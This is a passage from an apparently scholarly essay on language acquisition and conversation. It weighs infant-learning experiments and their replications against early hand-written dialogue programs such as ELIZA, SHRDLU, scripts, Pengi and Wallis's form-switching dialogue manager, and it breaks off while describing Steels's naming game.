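| English, live | 11 | none | 3.59 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin, video | 15 | about 50,000 | 2.79 | no better than the English group |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | about 50,000 | 1.48 | no better than the English group |

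The live Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised with Mandarin in Taiwan. The babies with recordings heard 50% more Mandarin than the live group but showed no sign of learning from it.

Ten babies are very few, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and so is the reason for it. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on eye gaze, suggests that a live person may hold a baby's attention better, give better clues to what the speech is about, or both. The attention scores only partly fit the first explanation, since the video group attended far more than the sound-only group but learned no more. The test also concerned only two consonants, so it doesn't show that the babies learned anything about what the Mandarin speakers were *doing*, which is what matters for a pragmatics-first account.

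Later experiments suggest that whether a partner responds matters more than whether they are in the same room. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to 36 children aged two to two and a half. The children learned the verbs from an adult in person or on a live video call, but not from a recording of an adult's video call with another child. Recordings are enough for some other kinds of learning. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes 12-month-olds who regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms just by hearing a CD at home, although babies needed a parent's involvement to learn words from educational videos.

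Infant research has a poor record when many laboratories repeat a finding, as the ManyBabies consortium has done since 2015 with some of the best-known results. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that the first project, run in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the melodic speech adults use with them. Several later projects found no effect, or the opposite of the expected one. None of the projects described in the paper repeats the Mandarin experiment.

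### Babbling at a toy car

In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade asked mothers of nine-and-a-half-month-olds to make certain sounds, either in reply to the baby's babbling or at unrelated moments. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers replied with a clear vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who got vowels in reply began to produce more such vowels, and babies who got words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Babies whose mothers spoke at unrelated moments didn't change how they babbled.

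The babies' new syllables had the same shape as their mothers' but not the same sounds, so the babies weren't simply copying. What they heard can't explain the result on its own, because both groups heard suitable models. A learner that only counts which sounds occur together would have no reason to behave differently in the two groups, but a learner that tracks what follows its own actions would. Wallis's child, with her record of activities, is a learner of the second kind.

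Babies also respond to an object that reacts to their babbling. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes a more recent experiment in which Goldstein's group put more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months in a playroom with either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. In one condition, the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when the baby babbled, about as often as the baby's own caregiver would have responded. In another, it did the same things on a schedule unrelated to the babbling. After ten minutes, the car or the stranger stopped responding. All the babies became more vocal, but those whose car had responded to their babbling did so the most. They grabbed the car, moved it about and babbled at it.

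Goldstein suggests that babies start with a "contingency detector" and need no prior knowledge of how people act. *Infants and Mobiles* reproduces the main pattern with a model that compares what happens after the infant vocalises with what happens otherwise. Its designers had to assume a baseline rate of vocalising, so the match covers only part of the experiment. Babies also learn from things even less sociable than a car. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) found that after only five minutes, six-month-olds began vocalising more to make coloured shapes appear on an iPad.

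These results fit Wallis's account quite well. A baby can join in an exchange, and come to expect the next move, before it has any idea that others have minds. But if coloured shapes are enough to produce this effect, the same mechanism can't explain by itself why babies go on to learn language rather than how to operate iPads, so something in what people do must also contribute.

Interaction helps partly because people adjust their speech to the child. Elmlinger, Schwade and Goldstein (2019), in *The ecology of prelinguistic vocal learning*, found that parents simplify the structure of their speech when they respond to babbling. A baby who babbles therefore hears simpler speech at a moment when she is listening. This gives statistical theorists a good explanation of why interaction helps, because it improves the data the child learns from. Interaction may also give the child a signal about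 what to keep saying, as Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, found when they trained small language models on caregivers' reactions.

### Words from one child's camera

If interaction mainly improves the data, a learner that never interacts should be able to learn from a recording of someone who did. Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that an Australian boy wore for a few hours at a time between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly his parents'.

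Their program has one network that turns a frame into a vector and another that turns an utterance into a vector. Training raises the similarity between vectors from the same moment and lowers it between mismatched ones. After training, the researchers gave the program a word such as "ball" with four pictures from the boy's world and took the picture with the most similar vector as its choice. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With photographs of objects it had never seen, it was right 35% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the frames and utterances before training, the program did little better than chance.

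This is strong evidence against the claim that connecting words to things requires taking part in interaction. The program has no body, goals or caregiver, and it learned only from co-occurrence. The achievement is modest, though, because the test covered 22 kinds of thing and no grammar, requests or replies. The pairs of frames and words also came from interactions that the program did not take part in, in which the boy turned his head toward what interested him and his parents talked about what he was doing.

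Kuhl's babies learned nothing from recordings, possibly because they lost interest. A baby in front of a television looks away, whereas a program processes every frame it gets. If live speakers help mainly by keeping babies interested, interaction is necessary for babies but not for language learning in general.

### Bear gone, ball gone

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks children need more than interest and good data. The terms "intention reading" and "pattern finding" are his, and Beuls and Van Eecke use an example to explain how the two work together:

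1. A child's stuffed bear disappears from sight and her caregiver says "bear gone". She guesses that the whole phrase is about the disappearance. This is intention reading, and at first she can rely only on the situation.
2. Later a ball disappears and the caregiver says "ball gone". She compares the two occasions. "Gone" and the vanishing are common to both, so she connects "bear" with the bear, "ball" with the ball, and "X gone" with the vanishing of whatever X is. This is pattern finding.
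3. Someone says "gimme bear". She already knows "bear", which helps her to guess that "gimme X" is a request to hand over X.

She can now understand "truck gone" without having heard it. Wallis's recorded sequences contain no such blank, so he has trouble explaining new sentences.

The guesses can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler of two years and two months who had heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when they left the day-care centre. At home the toddler said it when leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The child had learned that people use the phrase to say goodbye, but not what its words mean.

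Pattern finding has lost some of its support. In a famous 1999 experiment, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti". The babies then listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern ("wo fe wo") than to new ones that kept it ("wo fe fe"), so they seemed to have learned a rule with blanks in it. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650 babies aged five to twelve months. It found strong evidence of no effect, and the babies' age made no difference. Defenders of Tomasello can point out that the syllables meant nothing, whereas the child with the bear is older and has events to compare as well as sounds. Even so, the 1999 result can no longer be treated as proof that children come equipped to find abstract patterns in speech.

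Wallis objects to the other half. Tomasello (2008) describes goals as image-like representations of a future state of the world, and Wallis sees no need for the child to have them or to attribute them to anyone. A dog that gets excited when its owner picks up the lead may only know what usually happens next, without reading the owner's mind. The bear example doesn't settle this, because in step 1 the child only has to notice what is happening when the words are spoken. To test this, experimenters have to make what the speaker is talking about differ from what is happening in front of the child.

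### Which toy does she mean?

In the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin tested whether infants use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. While an infant played with one new toy, the experimenter looked into a bucket at another and named it with a made-up word. An infant who paired the word with whatever they were looking at themselves would attach it to the wrong toy. But when later asked for the toy by its new name, infants of 18 and 19 months tended to choose the one the experimenter had been looking at.

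In a 1996 follow-up, Baldwin and colleagues gave toddlers a single toy, so they couldn't confuse it with another. Some heard a new word from an adult who was looking at the toy with them, and others heard it from an adult behind a screen who seemed to be on the telephone. The word and the toy occurred together equally often in both groups, but only the first group learned the toy's name.

Both results count against learning from co-occurrence alone, but not against statistical learning in general, since a learner that also receives the direction of the speaker's gaze could discover that words go with what speakers look at. A pragmatics-first theorist can explain the telephone result by saying that the child recognises naming a toy for her and talking to somebody else as different practices. She doesn't need to think about the speaker's mind to tell them apart.

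Tomasello tried to rule out such explanations by having the speaker say a word before children could tell which object she meant. In a 1994 experiment he ran with Michelle Barton, an adult told two-year-olds, "Let's find the toma." She took a toy out of its hiding place, frowned at it and put it back, did the same with another, and finally pulled one out with obvious delight. Children later picked that toy as the toma, although it wasn't the first one they had seen after hearing the word, and the adult never said the word while holding it.

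According to Tomasello, the children understood what the adult was trying to find. But a child who has seen many searches knows that they end when somebody looks pleased and stops, so she could attach the word to whatever turns up at that point. I consider this experiment strong evidence that children know how an activity is meant to go, but weak evidence for anything beyond that.

Nameera Akhtar, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello came closer to a clean test in 1996. Two-year-olds played with three new toys with some adults. One adult left the room, and the others brought out a fourth toy. When she returned, she looked at all four and exclaimed that she saw a "gazzer". The children had played with every toy, but they tended to decide that the gazzer was the fourth one, the only toy new to her. To do this, a child has to keep track of what this adult has missed as well as remember how people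 usually name things.

Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith replied in 1998 with a version in which everyone was present for all the toys. Children and an adult played with the fourth toy at a special table with a glittery cloth, then went back to the other toys. The children again took the new word to mean the fourth toy. Samuelson and Smith concluded that the toy's unusual setting made it stand out in memory, and that its novelty to the speaker did not matter. In 2004, Gil Diesendruck and colleagues reported that two-year-olds used the special table as a clue to the word's meaning when the adult had gone there on purpose, but not when the move was an accident.

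This dispute about word learning is instructive because both sides accept the same behaviour but explain it differently. I think two-year-olds are sensitive to whether people do things deliberately. Whether this means they read intentions, or know that accidents aren't part of the game, depends largely on what the word "practice" is taken to include.

### What toddlers know about mistaken people

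Psychologists usually test for an understanding of other minds with a false-belief task. In the standard version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it. They generally give the right answer, the basket, from about age four. This fits Wallis's view that people learn to talk about beliefs only after they have learned to converse.

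Two later experiments suggested that children understand false beliefs much earlier. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when an adult who hadn't seen a toy move reached for the place it had moved to. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a mistaken person was about to search.

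Later studies have cast doubt on both findings. Lucie Zimmer's 2025 doctoral thesis describes the attempts to repeat them as mixed. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* reports that a considerable number of studies failed to find Southgate's effect in young children, and that some researchers think the method is unsuitable for infants. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, the pupil responses of 18-month-olds gave no sign that the children expected a person to act on her belief, whether true or false.

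The largest study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), used an easier test, which tested only whether viewers look in different places when a character knows something and when the character doesn't. The 703 adults clearly did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, even though toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated actions directed at a goal.

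Null results from infants are hard to interpret because, as McMillan and colleagues acknowledge, a larger sample doesn't reveal whether the infants lack the ability or the method failed to detect it. The toddlers may have understood but not looked where the researchers expected. Still, the claim that one-year-olds reason about false beliefs now lacks solid support, so any theory of language learning that depends on it is in doubt.

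Tomasello's account doesn't require children to understand false beliefs, since a child can grasp what an adult is looking at or trying to find without grasping that the adult is mistaken. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) propose an intermediate position, in which toddlers first understand beliefs in a practical way, by responding appropriately to a misinformed person in front of them, and can judge that person's view from outside only at preschool age. A toddler might point Dad to the cupboard when he looks for his keys in the drawer, but be unable to say where he thinks they are.

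Wallis could accept the first stage if the toddler has simply learned that people who search in the wrong place welcome some pointing. A similar explanation could cover the early looking experiments. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* mentions the suggestion that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". A memory for sequences would pick up this regularity, but applying it still takes some attention to other people's minds, because the child must remember what somebody else saw, which may differ from what she saw herself.

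### Naming strange figures

Adults can clearly work out what other people are thinking, so the question for them is how much they do it while talking. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had students work in pairs with a screen between them. Both students had the same 12 abstract figures made from tangram pieces, and one had to get the other to put them in the right order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

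Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 by the sixth. One figure was first described as a person who is ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and later just as "the ice skater". The partner helped to produce these names by asking questions, suggesting descriptions and saying when a description was good enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that two people achieve reference together and try to keep their *joint* effort small.

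The game is excellent evidence for pragmatics-first accounts in one respect. "The ice skater" comes to refer to the figure through a short history of use between two people, and no dictionary could have supplied that reference. But the students were already fluent speakers who knew about skating, so the game shows how people make new references, not how anyone first learns to refer. A symbolic program could also shorten its descriptions by storing each agreed name with a figure, but it would struggle to take part in agreeing on the name.

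Michael Schober and Clark then tested how well people understand a conversation when they hear every word but can't join in. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), a third person listened to the conversation and tried to arrange the same figures. All three began as strangers with the same background knowledge, yet the overhearers made more mistakes than the partners. Overhearers who began listening only in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start.

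Schober and Clark explain that a director stops describing a figure as soon as the partner accepts it, and an overhearer who needs one more detail can't ask for it. If understanding were only a matter of decoding words against shared knowledge, overhearers should have done as well as partners. Overhearers still placed most of the figures correctly, so a competent speaker can understand much of a conversation without taking part. A model that learns from transcripts is in a similar position, but it can learn from millions of conversations.

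A much larger experiment separated the effects of practice and feedback. Veronica Boyce, Robert Hawkins, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank (2024) had 1,319 people play in groups of two to six, and varied how much the listeners could say back. Descriptions became shorter with repetition in every condition. Small groups that could talk freely readily settled on names of their own, but large groups with little feedback struggled to do so.

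None of this shows that the partners keep models of each other's minds. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2000) sat adults at a set of shelves, some of which the person giving instructions couldn't see into. When that person asked for "the small candle", listeners often looked first at the smallest candle on the shelves, even though the speaker couldn't see it, and some reached for it. The listeners knew what the speaker could see but didn't always use that knowledge in time. Later experiments found that listeners give some weight to the speaker's view from early on.

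Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan (2003) found that people connect a name with the partner who used it. After one speaker had repeatedly called an object by a certain name, listeners were slow to find it when she switched to another. They weren't slowed in the same way when a new speaker used the new name. Perhaps they reasoned that the original speaker must mean something else, since she had dropped a perfectly good name. Or perhaps her voice reminded them of the earlier rounds and led them to expect the old name. Wallis's theory predicts the second, but the delay would be the same in either case.

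Melissa Duff and colleagues found better evidence about memory by studying people with amnesia, whose damaged hippocampus leaves them unable to form new memories of events. In 2006 they reported that such patients, playing the tangram game with a familiar partner, shortened their descriptions at about the normal rate. This fits the part of Wallis's account in which a learner absorbs regularities from many occasions, but it counts against the part in which people replay remembered episodes, because these patients had few to replay. A later study from the same group found that healthy speakers soon say "the ice skater", which assumes that both people know which one is meant, while the patients more often kept saying "an ice skater".

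## Conversation programs written by hand

The mechanism of a hand-written program is known because its author wrote it, whereas nobody can directly inspect the mechanism that lets people with amnesia shorten their descriptions at about the normal rate. If a hand-written program can hold some kind of conversation, its mechanism is enough for that kind, whatever mechanism people use. When the program fails, its author can usually find out why.

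### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. It works from a list of keywords, each with a rank and some rules for turning a sentence that contains it into a reply. The best-known list, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. When someone types "It seems that you hate me", the program does three things:

1. It scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank, "you".
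2. It matches the sentence against a pattern for that word (*anything, you, anything, me*), which cuts it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It puts the third piece into a template, "What makes you think I ... you", and prints the result.

If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or occasionally returns to a remark it has stored. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she types "Bullies", for which the program has no rule, and it prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her earlier remark.

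The question seems perceptive only because the reader finds a reason for it. Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because patients also find reasons for what a therapist says. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, rather than that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats, because he knows how therapy goes. ELIZA is therefore good evidence that a familiar practice can sustain a conversation in which one party understands nothing. Wallis compares ELIZA with the Roomba, since each works only in an environment that suits it.

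Outside that environment, ELIZA's weakness is that it never commits to a topic. If someone says "cheese burger" while booking a flight, a human agent will work hard to make sense of it, but Wallis (2021) points out in *Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)* that a pure chatbot can't tell that the remark is out of place. The paper reprints a conversation from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. The judge asked the program about its morning, and it replied, "Oh well, that's a pity!" She said she was sorry and asked what was a pity. The program accepted her apology, presumably because it had a rule for "sorry", and a few turns later she was typing swear words to it.

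### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he finished at MIT in about 1970, has the grammar and the meanings that ELIZA lacks. It controls a simulated robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. Given "a red cube which supports a pyramid", SHRDLU parses the phrase and turns it into a small search program:

1. Find an X that is a block, is red, and has the same length, width and height.
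2. Find a Y that is a pyramid.
3. Check that X supports Y.

To find what a phrase refers to, SHRDLU searches its list of facts about the table for matching objects. It also uses these facts while parsing. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block, or that the block is already in the box. If there is no blue pyramid on a block, SHRDLU drops the first reading. It also keeps track of what "it" refers to, and if the user says "the pyramid" when there are several, it replies that it doesn't know which one.

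Symbol grounding is not a problem for SHRDLU, because Winograd wrote down every object in its world. For the same reason, nobody could extend it to ordinary conversation. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through the sample dialogue line by line, and that a question outside it had only some probability of getting an answer. Wallis calls this kind of reasoning fragile. It worked for bricks on a table top, even on 1970s computers, but anything like common sense seemed to need an enormous amount of knowledge.

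### Scripts

In the 1970s Schank and Abelson tried to supply some of that knowledge as scripts. Their restaurant script lists roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, food, money), conditions for starting (the customer is hungry) and a series of scenes from entering to leaving. They described each event with a small set of primitive acts, such as PTRANS for moving something from place to place and MTRANS for passing on information.

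Suppose a program reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered chicken and left a large tip. It translates the first sentence into a PTRANS of John to a restaurant, which activates the restaurant script. It then matches the order and the tip to later scenes, and assumes the usual events happened in between. When someone asks whether John ate the chicken, the program answers yes, although the story doesn't mention eating.

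A script is very close to a practice, since both let someone predict the unmentioned parts. Wallis stresses that a script differs in consisting of "action descriptions produced in an armchair". In his sequences, the agent carries out the activities itself, so it takes part in the meal instead of reading about one, as Schank's program does.

Scripts were weakest when a program had to decide which one applied. In a much-repeated anecdote, FRUMP, a program from Schank's group that summarised news stories, read that the Pope's death had shaken the Western Hemisphere and reported an earthquake. It had a script for earthquake stories but applied it to the wrong story. Wallis's agent has the same difficulty when it searches its memories for the best fit.

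### Why Winograd changed his mind

By the 1980s Winograd had concluded that more facts wouldn't fix programs like SHRDLU. He set out his reasons in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores. In one of their examples, someone asks if there's any water in the refrigerator, and another person says yes. When the first person can't find any, the second explains that it's in the cells of the eggplant.

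The answer is true but useless. A programmer might patch the definition so that "water" means water that someone could drink. But a person trying to find out what made photographic plates in the refrigerator damp would want to know about any source of moisture, including eggplants. Winograd and Flores argue that no list of such conditions would be complete, because what counts as water depends on what people are trying to do, and people can't spell out all the background they rely on. SHRDLU's designer had settled the relevant background in advance by deciding what a block was and what anyone could do with one.

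This is a strong argument against writing the background down, but a weaker argument that computers can't acquire it. Today's language models answer the refrigerator question sensibly, though no one gave them a list of conditions for "water".

Winograd and Flores proposed that designers stop trying to make computers understand language and instead use them to support what people do with it. They treated language as a way of making commitments. Their central pattern, the "conversation for action", starts when A asks B to do something. B can promise, decline or make a counter-offer. If B promises, B later reports that the work is done, and A either declares herself satisfied or sends B back to finish it. The pattern specifies which moves each person can make at each point.

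The pattern became the basis for a product, The Coordinator, in which people labelled their electronic messages as requests, offers or promises. The program kept track of what each person owed and by when. It didn't need to understand the messages, because users had already classified them. In a 1990 report on how organisations were using software for group work, Christine Bullen and John Bennett found that people with The Coordinator used it mostly as ordinary email.

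The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known criticism in her 1994 paper *Do Categories Have Politics?* She argued that the labels were a means of controlling employees because they made each person's commitments visible and countable. She also drew on conversation analysis, in which what a turn does depends partly on how the next speaker takes it. "Could you look at this some time?" might be a request, a hint or a courtesy until somebody responds, but The Coordinator's user has to choose a label before sending the message. Winograd replied that large organisations need some explicit categories to coordinate their work, just as they need accounts. He may be right, but Suchman's second objection is still a problem for anyone who wants to program practices as fixed sequences of labelled acts.

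### Pengi and Sonja

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, kept the focus on action but dropped the labels for individual objects. Their program Pengi (1987) plays a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. Pengi's visual system keeps track of a few things by their role in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee I'm chasing" or "the block next to me". A fixed network of logic gates turns those few facts directly into the next move. A program in SHRDLU's style would instead give every bee a name, such as BEE-34, record its position and work out a plan. If a different bee comes closer, Pengi responds to that one and has no plan to revise.

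Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi played badly but in near real time. Still, it could get behind a block and kick it at a bee, which looks like planning to an observer.

Chapman's next program, Sonja, which he described in 1990, plays a dungeon game in much the same way but also takes short instructions from a human adviser, like those a friend watching the game might give. At each moment its network already generates several sensible moves, and an instruction that makes sense in the current scene helps determine which one Sonja makes, without being translated into a plan. The instruction "No, the other one" doesn't name an object, so Sonja can use it only because it's already heading for something and another thing of the same sort is in view.

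Of these early programs, Sonja best demonstrates that a listener can work out what words refer to from what it is doing, without a model of the whole world. It doesn't show where the activities come from, because Chapman designed them, along with the list of instructions. Sonja also follows advice but doesn't hold a conversation.

### Wallis's dialogue manager

Wallis thinks hand-written conversation programs fail in two opposite ways. ELIZA commits to nothing, while systems that work through a form or a fixed network of states commit too much. With these systems, a caller who changes her mind has to "start over", as many Communicator callers tried to do. His dialogue manager is meant to commit to one activity but stay ready to drop it.

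He borrowed its building blocks from VoiceXML, an industry standard for telephone services. Each activity is a form with slots. Each slot has rules for recognising what could fill it and prompts for when it's empty. The slot for a destination, for example, has rules that turn "London" into a code for Heathrow and a prompt such as "Where do you want to fly to?" Wallis puts several forms in a library and labels each with the goal it serves. After every utterance, the program goes through these steps:

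1. Check whether the utterance fills a slot in the current form (or otherwise moves it along). If so, give the form's next prompt.
2. If not, look through the library for a form that can use the utterance.
3. If there is one, print "Oh, you want to ..." followed by that form's goal, and make it the current form.
4. If there is none, say "Um..." and switch to finding out what the user wants.

Here is what happens when someone who is booking a flight mentions a hotel and then a cheeseburger.

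| The caller mentions | Current form | Does it fill a slot? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, next Tuesday | Flight | Yes, destination and date | Asks for something still missing, such as the departure city |
| The Waldorf Hotel | Flight | No, but it fits the hotel form | Confirms that the caller wants a room at the Waldorf, and switches |
| "Cheese burger" | Hotel | No, and it fits no other form | Hesitates, then tries to find out what the caller wants |

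The program does not work out why the caller mentioned the Waldorf. Wallis calls the method a "cheap trick" for recognising intentions. It relies on the observation that people don't do things at random, so someone who stops contributing to one activity has probably started another. In *Interruptions as speech acts*, Wallis and Edmonds (2017) call their approach to recognising intentions "(very) shallow".

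A designer with twenty forms would have to write 20 × 19 = 380 links to let callers switch from any form to any other. With Wallis's rule she writes none, because the slots determine when to switch.

The steps can also fail when the caller changes the subject. Suppose she asks, "Is there a hotel near Heathrow?" while the flight form still lacks a destination. "Heathrow" fills the slot, so the program never reaches step 2 and continues with the flight. Even if she does get her room at the Waldorf, nothing in the steps returns the program to the unfinished flight, whereas Mann's hungry child never lost track of his request for food. Wallis suggests that the program could ask to finish the flight first, but the designer would have to add this.

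### Silence and bananas

TalkML, a draft language for writing telephone services, develops the same idea. A designer writes *plans*, each with a goal and a trigger, which is a list of phrases that can start the plan. The program first compares the caller's words with the answers it expects at that point, and tries the triggers only if no answer matches. In one example, the program offers to tell a joke. If the caller says no, the program moves on to its goodbye plan. If she says "Bye" instead, which isn't one of the expected answers, the word triggers the goodbye plan.

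TalkML is interesting mainly for what it does when nothing matches. In conversation analysis, a turn can go unnoticed, be accounted for, or be sanctioned, and Wallis built sanctioning in as standard behaviour. In one example, a caller keeps talking about bananas to a service whose only purpose is to say hello. The program apologises for not understanding, then states its purpose and asks how it can help, then thanks the caller for using the service, then says goodbye, and finally hangs up. Wallis expects people to feel that the machine is within its rights.

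Wallis treats silence similarly. If a caller says nothing for three seconds after hearing her bank balance, the program says "Hello?", as though the line might have gone dead. Anyone still there will feel obliged to correct this mistake, perhaps with "One minute." The program doesn't need to understand the reply, because waiting a little longer is a reasonable response to nearly anything she might say. This is a neat way to use a social norm in place of comprehension, and it would work just as well if he were wrong about how people understand each other.

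### Planning systems

The dialogue manager's overall design comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed for agents that have to act in a changing world. Such a program keeps a record of what it takes to be true (beliefs), its goals (desires) and what it has committed to doing (intentions). It carries out one step of a plan, checks what has changed, and decides whether to continue. It selects its plans from a library rather than inventing them.

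TRAINS, which James Allen's group built in the 1990s, worked more like the program that he and Perrault had described in 1980, and reasoned about the user's mind and about possible plans. *Mind Reading at Work* (Wallis 2021) compares two ways of taking a telephone order for "Peperoni, peppers, no olives" when nobody has mentioned a pizza. A TRAINS-style system would work out a shared model of a pizza with the caller, then plan how to make one. Wallis's program finds that the words fill the topping slots in one of its forms, and replies that the caller wants to order a pizza. The caller may be picturing a pizza, but the program has only a specification for a process and doesn't need to share the picture.

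Wallis reasons that a program gains nothing by recognising an intention that it can't serve. This holds for a pizzeria, and it means his approach takes much less work than reasoning about minds, but it also limits how helpful the program can be. In another paper from 1980, Allen and Perrault discuss a traveller who asks when the Montreal train leaves, and a clerk who gives the time and adds the gate. A program that reasons about plans can work out that a person catching a train will need to find it, even if nobody anticipated this question. Wallis's program mentions the gate only if its author thought of it.

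### Taking out the goals

Wallis dropped goals from his theory after about twenty years because he noticed that his own program hardly used them. The program finds the hotel form because "Waldorf" fits a slot, and would find it even if the label were blank. The label matters only in step 3, when the program gives the caller its interpretation of what she wants. His account of the hungry child grew out of this discovery.

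The argument holds for the program itself, but Wallis also says that designers should group slots by considering what users are trying to achieve. A flight form asks for a date and a destination because its designer knows why people fly. Removing the label therefore removes the goal from the program, but the designer still used that goal to choose the slots. To show that conversation needs no goals, someone would have to build a program that works out for itself which slots go together.

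Wallis would keep the labels because they also help the program explain what it is doing. When a caller insists on "absolutely no olives", he imagines the pizza program asking whether olive oil is all right and, if the question puzzles her, explaining that it was checking for allergies. In his trials with a person secretly standing in for the computer, the stand-in kept announcing what she was about to do and asking if that was okay. Callers can correct a wrong guess about what they want only if they know what the guess was.

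### What the user trial tested

No published study appears to have tested the switching method with users. Wallis writes in the TalkML paper that whether the mechanism is good enough is an empirical question, and he leaves it to others with more resources.

Wallis did run a trial of a different system, an automated telephone directory, which he summarises in Rieser and Muller's *DialWatt* (2014), a volume of workshop proceedings. Students called it to get staff members' numbers, and Wallis chose the tasks so that only 20% were achievable, however good the system was. One version simply failed at the rest, while the second failed just as often but told callers what it was trying to do to help. Callers rated the second version much better on a standard questionnaire, and their ratings were positive overall.

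The result suggests that people mind failure less when they can see that the system tried, which fits the indignation of the woman from Duluth when a system told her bluntly that it had no records. But the program was a demonstrator with canned phrases that worked only for the tasks in the trial, so the trial didn't test whether a program can follow a caller from one activity to another. The TalkML paper doesn't give the number of callers and concedes that no sensible person would design an experiment with so few. Wallis reports significance at the 95% level, which means that if callers liked both versions equally, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Wallis wrongly takes it to mean a one-in-twenty chance that a repeat would come out differently.

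Wallis and Edmonds (2019), in *How Language Works & what machines can do about it*, describe the goal-labelled forms and cite this trial as a success for "an intentional approach". They say it succeeded because callers could tell that the system wanted to help. If they are right, the trial is evidence that people attribute intentions to whoever they are talking to, which is awkward for Wallis's later view that conversation doesn't require this.

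Wallis (2010), in *A Robot in the Kitchen*, reports a less encouraging test in people's homes, where they often ignored the robot companion his project had built. The robot chose its words with simple rules and fixed states, so the result doesn't count against form-switching either. It does show that even a good next move doesn't help if the person isn't taking part in the conversation.

### Someone has to write it all

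Every program in this section depends on its author having foreseen what users would do. Early on, this seemed manageable. Wallis recalls Schank's remark that it's hard to think of a thousand things that you know a hundred things about, which would put a person's knowledge at under 100,000 facts. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, continued for decades but was never finished. Wallis thinks its initial funding was well spent, because the project established that nobody knew how to represent meanings independently of context.

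His own answer to the problem of coverage relies on people's sense of what they can fairly expect from a pizzeria. The designer needs to provide only for reasonable requests, and the program can politely turn away the rest. This works for services with a narrow purpose, but even there each new form can interfere with the others, as the hotel near Heathrow shows. Twenty forms make 190 pairs that might compete for the same words.

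Casual conversation has no such boundary. In the chat room that Wallis studied, a user said that baseball was his favourite sport, and another answered that hers was sleeping. When the man from West Virginia told her that he lived in Beckley, she mentioned that her dad lived in Clay, and the topic ended there. Wallis explains her reply by saying that she had a behaviour for talking about West Virginia. A designer would have to write that behaviour, another for baseball, and more for anything else that strangers might bring up.

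In 2022 he was working on SINDL (Spoken Interactive Narrative Description Language), which lets authors write interactive stories for a machine to read aloud. Listeners can murmur along or take the story in another direction. SINDL makes the stories easier to write, but an author still has to write them. He hoped eventually to take behaviours directly from transcripts of people standing in for machines, using single episodes exactly as they happened, but he said the transcripts didn't exist yet.

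## Artificial learners trained through interaction

If nobody can write down every behaviour, perhaps a machine can develop its own through exchanges. Researchers have tried this since the 1990s. They write the rules of the exchange, and sometimes a set of meanings, and leave the machine to work out the words.

### The naming game

In 1995 the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels described simulated agents that start without any words and end up with a shared vocabulary. In his naming game, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random and shows them some objects. One agent names an object, the other points to the object it connects with that name, and the first shows which one it had in mind. Each agent keeps a list of words for every object, with a score from 0 to 1 for each word. The amounts differ between versions, but a simple set of rules goes like this:

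1. The speaker uses its highest-scoring word for the object. If it has none, it invents one and scores it 0.5.
2. If the listener has the same word for that object, the exchange succeeds. Both agents add 0.1 to the word's score and take 0.1 off any other words they have for the object.
3. If the listener doesn't have the word, the exchange fails. The speaker takes 0.1 off the word's score, and the listener adds the word to its own list at 0.5.
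4. An agent drops any word whose score reaches 0.

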